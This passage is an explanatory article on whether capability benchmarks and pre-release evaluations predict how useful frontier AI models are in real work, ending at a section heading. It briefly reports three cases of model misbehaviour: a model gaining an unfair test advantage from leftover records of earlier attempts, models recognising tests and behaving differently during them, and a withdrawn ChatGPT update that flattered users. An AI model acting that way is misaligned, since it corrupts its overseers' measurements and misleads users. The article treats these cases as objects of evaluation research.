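# Do capability evaluations predict how useful frontier AI models are after release?

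## What capability evaluations measure and how release decisions use them

Companies that build large AI models test them before release in areas such as mathematics, programming, scientific knowledge and office work. Whoever then decides whether to release a model mainly wants to know whether it will serve people well. The test scores are only indirect evidence of this, and a model can turn out to be either more useful or less useful than its scores suggest.

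A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under set conditions and scores it by a set rule. A benchmark is a fixed, shared collection of test tasks with a common scoring rule, used to compare models. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the simplest test as giving the model an input and applying grading logic to the output. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the attempt succeeded. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatic grading, often by another language model, as increasingly central to how organisations compare capabilities.

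Many current tests are for agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a file editor or a web browser. An agent needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory. Testers usually run the agent in a container, an isolated copy of a computer environment, so that its mistakes don't affect live systems. They can reset the container after every attempt, which keeps an agent from using what earlier attempts left behind. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the record of code changes from earlier attempts.

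Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance. Deployment is the use of a model for real purposes, by the public or inside the company that made it.

### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, and developers widely reported scores on it after its launch in August 2024. Each task began as a real problem that someone reported to one of twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a bug in SymPy, an algebra library, as an example of a sound task. A user had found that the function kernS, which turns a typed formula into an algebraic expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The report included the error message, which showed that the function used a variable before giving it a value, and the few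 lines of code that caused the crash.

The model gets the text of that report and the SymPy codebase from before the maintainers fixed the bug. Brand and Denain (2025) observe in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a maintainer would have seen the same report and code. The model has to use its harness to find the function, work out why it fails and write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. It doesn't see the maintainers' fix or the tests that will decide the result.

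A program grades the patch by applying it and running two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed on the old code and passed after the maintainers' fix; for this task, one of them checks that kernS now turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the right expression. The "pass-to-pass" tests already passed before the fix and check that the patch hasn't broken other behavior. The model solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of the 500 tasks it solves. The score does not depend on whether the patch is readable or whether the maintainers would have accepted it.

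OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified, with three developers reviewing each. It dropped any task in which at least one of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. The screening also shaped what the benchmark covers. According to Brand and Denain, the annotators expected an experienced engineer to need under fifteen minutes for 39% of the tasks and between fifteen minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. Nearly half of the benchmark's tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. Despite this screening, OpenAI later stopped reporting the score because of faulty tests and because models had seen solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

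The harness can affect the score as much as the model does. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks in an easier subset of the original benchmark with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Brand and Denain measured a score of 33% for a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on SWE-bench Verified, while its developer had reported 57.6% with different software. A score therefore describes a model and a harness together. Customers may well run the same model with other software, and could get worse or better results than the published score.

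### Three claims that a score may be taken to support

If a new model solves 80% of the tasks in an evaluation, a developer might conclude that the model can do this kind of task, that it will do such tasks in ordinary use, or that people will be better off for having it. These claims are progressively stronger, and each needs different evidence.

The last of them is about usefulness, which means how much using the model improves a person's or organisation's results, after accounting for the time and effort spent instructing it and checking its work. For example, a programmer might be able to fix a bug herself in fifteen minutes. If she spends ten minutes describing it to the model and another ten checking the patch, she has lost time, even if the patch passes every test.

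Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give a way to keep track of what each step up requires. They write the general pattern as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of extra assumptions and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw. The more ambitious the conclusion, the more A has to contain.

A modest inference from a test score is that the model will do about as well on other tasks of exactly the same sort. This holds if the model did not train on the test tasks, the tasks are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. There are usually enough tasks. With 500 independent tasks and a score of 80%, the margin of error from chance alone is about 3.5 percentage points either way. The other two conditions are harder to meet for SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks are public and its makers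 picked them for clarity.

For a score to predict how useful a model is in ordinary work, it has to hold up on other tests of the same ability, and the tasks and scoring rule have to capture what matters in that work. Consistency across repeated attempts matters too. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, which someone who relies on it every day will notice.

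Basing a release decision on a benchmark score requires further evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that a rule such as "release the model if it scores above 80%" reflect actual benefit, treat different groups fairly and have no harmful effects on the wider system. Adding another thousand bug fixes to the benchmark would not show whether the rule meets any of these requirements.

Their main case study offers some support for benchmarks. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image recognition test, with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the original, but their ranking stayed the same. If that pattern carries over to frontier models, benchmarks are more reliable for a developer checking whether a new model beats the old one than for a customer deciding how much work to hand over. It may well not carry over, since sorting photographs is very different from helping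 someone do their job.

### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists long ago developed terms for these problems in tests of people. One is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. Anthropic then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the grading and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%, so much of the original shortfall came from how the model was tested.

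Predictive validity is how well a test result predicts a later outcome outside the test. For AI models, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the question as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use to test models. Students take it without calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score could therefore be a fair measure of competition mathematics and still not predict well how the model handles large, awkward numbers.

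Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the papers, 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and even such tasks leave out the person who has to use the answer.

### The stages of a release

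Benchmarks are only the first step in a release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI wrote after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered users, describes the company's release process. Other developers' processes differ, but the steps usually follow roughly this order.

**Offline evaluations** are all the tests run before real users see the model, including benchmarks. They are quick and repeatable. They show whether the new model has improved or worsened on known tasks, but they can only cover what someone thought to write a task for. OpenAI treats them as "a proxy for how useful our model is".

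Experts also test models by hand. OpenAI's staff talk to each new model and call the exercise "vibe checks". A person can follow up an odd answer, or notice a tone that no scoring rule covers, but the sample is small and the results depend heavily on personal judgement. Safety evaluations happen around the same time and can block a launch, but they mostly test what harm the model could do.

**Internal use.** OpenAI's list has no separate entry for internal use, though it comes early for other products. Anthropic recalls that Claude Code, its programming agent, began with quick changes in response to feedback from employees and outside users, and that formal evaluations came later. At this stage employees first try the model on real work, with its half-stated requirements, and can find out over weeks whether it saves them effort. But they are unusual users, because people who build language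 models presumably know how to get good results from them.

In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives users either the old version or the new one and compares the results. This is the first stage that can show what difference the new model itself makes for ordinary users. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are more signs of usefulness than measures of it. Anthropic says such tests take days or weeks and reveal little about why a metric changed. A limited preview, in which volunteers try the model early, produces more detailed comments but lacks the random comparison.

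After **general release**, people use a model for their own purposes, including ones nobody planned for. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before. Earlier stages could not have sampled this use because it had barely begun.

After release, the developer monitors complaints, errors and usage for as long as the model is in service. The reasons given by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) include confirming that a system works reliably in real conditions and tracking unforeseen outputs and drift, which is gradual change in how the system behaves or in what people ask of it. Monitoring comes closest to measuring what the developer wanted to know at the outset, but it is the last step, and any problem it finds has already reached users.

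### The "evaluation gap"

Release decisions therefore have to rest largely on early, indirect evidence. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on benchmarks and similar tests. They conclude that performance on such tests "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", a problem they call the evaluation gap. They add that tests before release often seem to overstate usefulness.

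Some of their reasons concern the tests themselves. Many tests are out of date or cover a narrow set of tasks. Models may have trained on the questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memory, and most developers neither track nor disclose whether this has happened. Multiple-choice formats let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Other reasons concern the difference between testing and real use. Automated tests in controlled conditions leave out much of what makes real work difficult, and no tester can foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose system. Models have also become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

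Benchmarks can miss large drops in reliability. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Because the researchers changed these models on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how common such a gap is among ordinary releases.

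The review covers research from before December 2025, and the models have changed since. According to the review, tests could also err the other way, because models that reason step by step before answering get better with more computing power, and this can happen long after the developer has finished testing. A score from a small computing budget may then understate what the same model does for a customer who allows it a larger one.

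## Why an accurate test score can mispredict usefulness

A test score can be a poor forecast of how useful a model will be even if no questions leaked into training, the grader makes no mistakes, and there are so many questions that chance barely affects the score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement, explains that more questions and better statistics give a more precise estimate of performance on the benchmark's own kind of question, but don't show that the result carries over to other tasks. Simple arithmetic explains much of the resulting error, which can make the score overstate or understate the model's usefulness.

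### The mix of tasks

A benchmark score is an average, so it depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark includes. If a model fails on 2% of easy tasks, 10% of medium ones and 50% of hard ones, it will fail more often than it did on the test in a workplace with a much larger share of hard tasks.

| Kind of task | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of work | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
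| Easy | 2% | 60% | 20% | −0.8 points |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Hard | 50% | 10% | 50% | +20 points |

On the test, the model fails on 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.2% of tasks. At work it fails on 0.2 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 28.4%, about three times as many. Its failure rate on each kind of task is the same as on the test, but the hardest kind makes up half of the work and only a tenth of the test.

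In general, if f_i is the failure rate on tasks of kind i, p_i is their share of the test and q_i is their share of the work, then

failure rate at work − failure rate on the test = Σ (q_i − p_i) f_i

Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so a model that failed equally often on every kind of task would have no gap. A gap appears only when the model fails more often on some kinds of task than others and the two mixes differ. The gap can also be negative. In an office where 85% of the tasks are easy and the rest are medium, the model would fail 3.2% of the time, about a third of its failure rate on the test.

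The mix of easy and hard tasks can even reverse the ranking of two models, although the ranking held steady in the ImageNet study. Suppose a rival model fails on 8% of easy tasks, 12% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones. Its failure rate on the test is 10.4%, slightly worse than the first model's, but it does better than the first model at this workplace, where it fails on 15.2% of tasks.

The mix of tasks in tests does differ from the mix in real work. Zora Z. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford matched tasks from agent benchmarks to statistics on American jobs. They found that the tests lean towards software development while most people's work is more varied, according to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The formula also rests on the generous assumption that a "hard" task at work is no harder than a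 "hard" task on the test.

### Artificial jagged intelligence

Economists have started to model this unevenness. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes AI systems that look reliable on average but fail on the tasks a particular organisation uses most. Its main result is that losses in deployment exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most-used tasks are the ones the system handles worst. To match the formula above, "most-used" has to mean used more than on the benchmark. If 30% of a firm's tasks are hard and 60% of the benchmark's are, the firm's losses would still be smaller.

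Gans concludes that organisations may need to audit their own mix of tasks before committing to a system, and that providers should publish scores by task category so customers can reweight them. He also argues that public benchmarks hide the value of targeted fixes. In the example above, halving the failure rate on hard tasks would improve the test score by 2.5 points and the result at work by 12.5.

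An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), uses a different model to show why such failures might persist as AI improves. The model places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates those in between from the nearest point on each side. The true answer drifts randomly along the line, so the estimate is least reliable in the middle of a gap. Averaged over a gap of length X, the expected squared error is X/6.

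He compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, when the known points lie at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected error is then 1/(3λ), double what the average gap would suggest. Someone who can't tell the safe tasks from the risky ones should use the system only if they can tolerate an error of that size.

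Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. In this analogy, bigger models make smaller errors everywhere, but the errors are as uneven as before.

Knowing where a model is unreliable helps users a great deal. When users who can't see how reliable each answer is would only break even, Gans's formulas imply that users who could see it would get about a third of the benefit of a flawless system by declining the risky tasks. Real users have to learn where the model is reliable from experience, which Gans expects to be slow when tasks differ in many ways.

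Gans doesn't fit this theory to data. The doubling also depends on the evaluator counting every gap equally. A benchmark that drew its tasks at random from real use would weight them as users do, which would eliminate the error.

### When using a model saves time

Even a failure rate measured on exactly the right tasks doesn't settle whether a model is worth using. Let T be the time a task takes by hand, p the probability that the model succeeds, and c the time a person spends instructing the model and checking its work. If the model fails, the person does the task by hand after all. The expected time with the model is c + (1 − p)T, so the expected saving is

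T − [c + (1 − p)T] = pT − c

Using the model saves time when c < pT.

A benchmark score estimates how often a model succeeds, but the time a model saves also depends on how long the task takes by hand and how long it takes to instruct the model and check its work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and instructing the model and checking its answer takes five minutes. If the model is right half the time, the average saving is 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 25 minutes. Another model might be right 90% of the time on an hour-long task but take an hour to instruct and check, perhaps because someone has to look up every citation in a legal brief. The average saving is then 0.9 × 60 − 60 = −6 minutes, a loss of six minutes per task. Benchmark scores leave out both of these times, which may be why experienced developers in a 2025 trial worked more slowly with AI tools that tested well.

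The formula assumes that checking catches every error, that a failed attempt is worthless but does no damage, that the finished work is equally good with or without the model, and that the person does nothing else while the model runs. Some of these assumptions make the formula understate the saving, because a failed draft often contains something usable and people can do other work while they wait.

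The assumption about checking matters most when the person misses failures. Suppose that in the first example the person misses one failure in ten, or 5% of all tasks, and that each missed failure later takes ten hours to fix. The person avoids an hour of redoing the task but later loses ten. That is a net loss of 540 minutes per missed failure, or 27 minutes averaged over all tasks, which turns the 25-minute saving into a two-minute loss.

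Knowing in advance which tasks the model will succeed at is also valuable here. For example, a person might have tasks that each take an hour by hand, and a model that succeeds at half of them but needs 40 minutes of instructing and checking each time. If she tries the model on every task and redoes the failures by hand, she loses ten minutes per task on average. If she can tell beforehand which half will succeed, she can use the model only for those, saving 20 minutes on each and an average of ten minutes across all the tasks.

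Whether she can learn this depends partly on how consistent the model is. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions ten times each and calculated a reliability score, where 100% means a model always passes or always fails a given question. Scores ranged from 76.3% to 90.2% and did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Two models with the same benchmark score can therefore differ a lot in how easy they are to learn.

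### Errors over long tasks

Many benchmarks consist of short tasks, and a high score on them may not predict success on long ones. If a model gets each step right with probability s, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability s^n. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time.

By the same calculation, a score can also understate progress. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a benchmark of single steps, but it would raise the chance of finishing the 100-step task from 37% to about 90%. Customers with long tasks might find the new model far more useful than the old one, even though the two models' published scores are almost the same.

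This calculation no longer holds if the model can recover from errors. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 1% error rate per step becomes 0.1% in effect, and the chance of finishing is again about 90%. Recovery works when mistakes are visible and reversible. A programming agent gets an error message when its code crashes and can try again. But an agent that misreads a figure in a report gets no such message, and one that emails the wrong customer can't take the email back.

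The steps are also unlikely to be independent. In an extreme case, a model might get every step right on 99% of tasks and every step wrong on the other 1%. It would still get 99% of steps right, but it would finish 99% of tasks rather than 37%. Errors can also cluster more harmfully, if a false statement in the model's notes misleads it at every later step. The 37% therefore illustrates the risk of relying on short tests more than it predicts performance on long tasks, which testers have to measure directly.

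### Reporting the best of many variants

Before a release, a developer may try many versions of a model, its prompts and its harness. Suppose it has 20 variants, each of which would get 70% of questions right in the long run. On a test of 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above 70%, or roughly 76%. A developer that reports the highest score will therefore overstate that variant's accuracy by about six points on average, even though each of the 20 measurements was fair.

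Fowler and colleagues give an approximate formula for this inflation:

σ √(2 ln L / G)

Here L is the number of candidates, G is the number of tries behind each candidate's score, and σ is the random spread of a single try. For this example the formula gives 7.9 points, which is somewhat too high because there are only 20 candidates. The formula still shows that the inflation grows slowly as a developer adds variants and shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. With 5,000 questions instead of 200, the same 20 variants would inflate the score by only about 1.2 points.

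In practice the inflation is often smaller, because the variants answer the same questions and chance affects their scores in much the same way. Fowler and colleagues found in simulations that the inflation fell when models' results were correlated. In their benchmark data, naively picking the apparent best model for each question overstated accuracy by an average of 1.2%. The worst case was BigCodeBench, a programming test, where the naive estimate was 53.6% and the corrected estimate was 49.1%.

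A developer can remove this inflation by testing the winning variant again on fresh questions. If all 20 variants were equally good, the winner's score would fall back to about 70%. Fresh questions of the same kind won't help if the developer picked the variant because it suits the test's format or grader, as critics said Meta did with Llama 4 in 2025. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes the same distinction by modeling a score as true quality plus systematic bias plus noise. More testing reduces the noise but not the bias. In the model, noise grows as a benchmark ages because its questions become too easy or leak into training.

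### Scores that are too low

The success rate p, treated so far as a fixed property of the model, also depends on elicitation. A tester who puts less effort into elicitation than customers do will underestimate the model.

ARC-AGI-3, a clear recent case, is a set of small, game-like environments without instructions, in which a model has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, compares two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

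GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning testers allowed, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. The 99.9% result also cost less than the 62.7% one, about $19,000 against $26,000, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things. The Decoder reported that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action.

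The gap remained in the next version. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with the provider adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things. The standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between developers, while the adapter comes closer to what a customer would get from a product that uses OpenAI's memory features. Neither score measures usefulness at work. ARC Prize points out that the environments have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. Around the time of the 100% score, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported user complaints about failures. These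 complaints are anecdotal but compatible with a perfect score on this kind of test.

Elicitation also keeps improving after release, as customers find better prompts and companies build better products. In 2022, ChatGPT made an existing kind of model useful to millions of people, largely by giving it a chat interface.

Fowler and colleagues tried to estimate how much performance single scores leave out. They gave 21 models questions from 16 benchmarks, with ten tries at each question. They then calculated how well an oracle would do if it always sent each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. After correcting for the inflation that comes from picking the best of many results, they found that the oracle made 54% fewer errors than the best single model on each benchmark. When the oracle could also look at ten answers from every model and keep the best, it made 82% fewer.

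The 82% in the paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance", is a reduction in errors. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 95.2%. The 54% is an average of percentage reductions in errors, so a rise in accuracy from 97.4% to 99.5% on an easy programming test counts as an 80% improvement. Average accuracy with that oracle rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, or about 36% fewer errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line, it rose from 40.8% to 49.0%.

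A bigger problem with the 82% result is that its oracle picks the best answer using a judge that is free and never wrong. A user who had such a judge for every question would have little need for the model. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the oracle reached 100%, but this is weak evidence of scientific ability because ten random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 94% of the time. Generating all those answers also raised the average cost per question from about $0.17 to $9.34, before any checking. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that real judges add cost and error. Most of them work at Martian, a company that sells software for choosing between models.

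Still, some users can get part of this gain. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can ask several models for a patch and keep one that passes, without spending much of her own time. This raises p in the time-saving formula while keeping c low. A lawyer who has to read every draft in full can't keep c low this way.

### Three proposed structural failures

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) define utility as how much using an AI system changes a person's ability to reach a goal. They attribute the gap between benchmarks and utility to three recurring failures, which they support with a table of cases from education, software, healthcare and law.

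"Proxy displacement" means treating something easy to measure as if it were the thing people care about. It has the best support of the three. In one case, about 40% of the programs that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot wrote had a known type of security weakness, which tests of whether code works don't detect. The researchers had chosen programming scenarios where such weaknesses were likely, so the 40% figure has a task-mix problem of its own, but it shows that code can pass its tests and still be unsafe. In another case, lawyers submitted six fluent court opinions that ChatGPT had made up.

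"Temporal collapse" means mistaking good results with AI today for a lasting improvement in what people can do. Suppose a worker relies on a model until her own skills fade, and a task that once took her 60 minutes by hand now takes 90. In the time-saving formula, with p = 0.5 and c = 5, the model's apparent saving rises from 25 minutes to 40, although she has only become worse at the job. To avoid this mistake, Mondal and Bhardwaj propose comparing people with their own ability before they started using the system. Their evidence that such losses of skill occur is more limited. In one case, they infer from older memory research that AI summaries "plausibly" harm learning. In another, they report only that concerns persist about students' unassisted work.

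"Distributional concealment" means that a good average hides bad results for some groups. It is the task-mix problem applied to people instead of tasks. In Mondal and Bhardwaj's invented example, a coding assistant has a benefit of +0.4 for senior engineers and −0.3 for junior engineers. With only these two groups, the average is positive if more than about 43% of the engineers are senior, even though every junior is worse off.

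The three categories help identify what a test leaves out, but the cases are much weaker evidence of how often benchmarks mislead. The paper gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places, and its table lists 28. Around a dozen don't involve generative AI, including a sepsis warning system, a criminal risk score, a tenant-screening score and heart monitor alarms. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a remedy that includes comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together, then tracking the results over time and by group. They illustrate it with hypothetical numbers and haven't yet tried it in a real deployment.

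They also answer the objection that better benchmarks would be enough, arguing that harder questions can't turn fluency into correctness or show how a person's skills change over months. That seems right, however many cases they have. But the number of cases does matter to their claim that the gap between scores and usefulness is systematic. The table can't establish that claim, because they chose systems that had scored well and then fallen short, which ruled out any model that tested poorly and proved useful.

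## Benchmark solutions judged by the people who would use them

A fairer way to look for a gap between scores and usefulness is to take several models' solutions to one benchmark and ask the people who would use them to judge them again. This keeps the tasks and solutions the same and changes only the grader. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, did this for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of bugs from open-source projects. It asked maintainers, the people who run such projects, whether they would merge the models' patches into the main codebase.

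### METR's review by maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (software testing). They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and late 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, much as they would any other contribution, and either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

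The main comparison counts a patch as rejected if it failed the benchmark's tests. To check whether this was fair, METR also showed the maintainers 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks. A valid patch had failed the tests on only one of those tasks.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent judges either, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a normalised score of 34/68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. Normalising therefore narrows the gap between a model's test score and its acceptance rate. If the same model passed the tests on 60% of tasks, the gap would be 26 points before normalising and 10 points after.

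The maintainers' normalised acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). The raw gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and wrote a patch the maintainers would merge on about 23%, or 33% after normalising. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the models' test-passing patches, compared with 68% of the human patches.

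METR's error estimates leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is considerable with only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the normalised gap between roughly 16 and 30 points, still well above zero. The gap also doesn't seem to come from fussiness about final details. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the models' scores still fell by roughly half.

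Maintainers rejected many patches for poor code quality, such as bad style or ignoring the project's conventions. Other patches passed the tests but broke other code or didn't fix the reported bug. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 didn't have many more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

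### Whether the gap is growing

METR also fitted straight lines to the scores by release date. The normalised acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, which suggests that the gap is growing. But the standard error is 5.5, so the result isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and there are only five models. Without GPT-5, the one model that wasn't the best on the benchmark when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap shrank by 12.1 points a year in scikit-learn but grew by more than 20 in Sphinx and pytest. There is much better evidence that a gap exists, since it appears in all three projects.

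Joel Becker, one of the researchers, has argued that even a tenfold gap would close quickly if AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder. At that rate, closing the gap would take 10 to 20 months. This assumes that mergeable work improves about as quickly as test scores do, and five models are too few to show whether it does.

### What the study leaves open

The set-up probably made the models look worse than they would in practice. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. All the model patches came from one harness, run by the research group Epoch AI, whose scores tend to be lower than the developers' own. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. If that made them more lenient, the 68% baseline is too high and the normalised gap too large.

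Other features of the study helped the models. METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, and it removed stray debugging files from the patches. The bugs were also old, and the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, but it is harder to say whether these differences from normal review helped or hurt the models.

METR claims that a score of 60% doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues to a maintainer's satisfaction. It doesn't claim that the models can't write mergeable code, and thinks better prompts and elicitation could fix many of the problems. It also doesn't claim that people would have done better under the same conditions, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

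### An earlier comparison on larger tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller comparison from the previous August that used 18 tasks from METR's trial of experienced developers. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic harness, passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged none mergeable.

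However, only four of those 15 had passed the tests. Even with none of the four accepted, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 50%, so the result is weak evidence of how often test-passing patches fall short. The reviews are more informative about what was missing. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had missed.

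A patch that nobody would merge can still save time. METR estimated that someone would need 26 minutes on average to bring these four patches up to standard, while the original tasks took maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Using the model would therefore save time if instructing it and checking its work took less than about 50 minutes. METR calls its estimates very rough, and the people who made them were not the projects' maintainers.

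The two studies differ too much to show a trend from "none" to "about half". The human patches in the earlier study changed over 500 lines on average, against about 17 in the later one. The earlier study's reviewers also knew that a model had written the code, penalised missing tests, and had no human patches as a baseline.

### Evidence on 2026 models

No one seems to have directly repeated METR's review with models from 2026. The closest thing is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 projects helped build the tasks and wrote down what a patch must do before they would merge it. In one task, the model has to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program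 prints the same text either way, but the patch fails because a later change to the function could send the two parts of the message to different places.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra on a harder version of the benchmark. A patch that misses any essential requirement gets zero, and other patches can lose points for lesser faults, so somewhat more than 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches may have met every essential requirement. The best models still often fall short of maintainers' standards on difficult tasks. These scores can't be compared with METR's 24 points, because the tasks are different and programs and language models, rather than the maintainers themselves, apply the maintainers' criteria.

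Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, compared patches from 18 recent models with human developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified. They took patches that had passed the tests, removed one block of changes at a time and reran the tests to see whether the block was necessary. On average, 11% of the blocks in the models' patches were unnecessary, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches, so these models don't seem to add more unnecessary code than people do. This result depends on which changes in behavior the tests detect, though. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as necessary if removing it changed the program's behavior in the way the developers' fix had, the human patches had a smaller share of unnecessary blocks than the models' patches.

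In everyday use, agents do better than METR's results might suggest. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that GitHub projects merged 71% of 33,596 contributions from coding agents. In these cases, people choose which jobs to give an agent and can ask for corrections, and the person who merges the code may well have requested it.

Even a merge doesn't prove that the code works. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent contributions and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human contributions in the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches meant to make software faster. Eighteen did, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down.

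### Tests that reject good work

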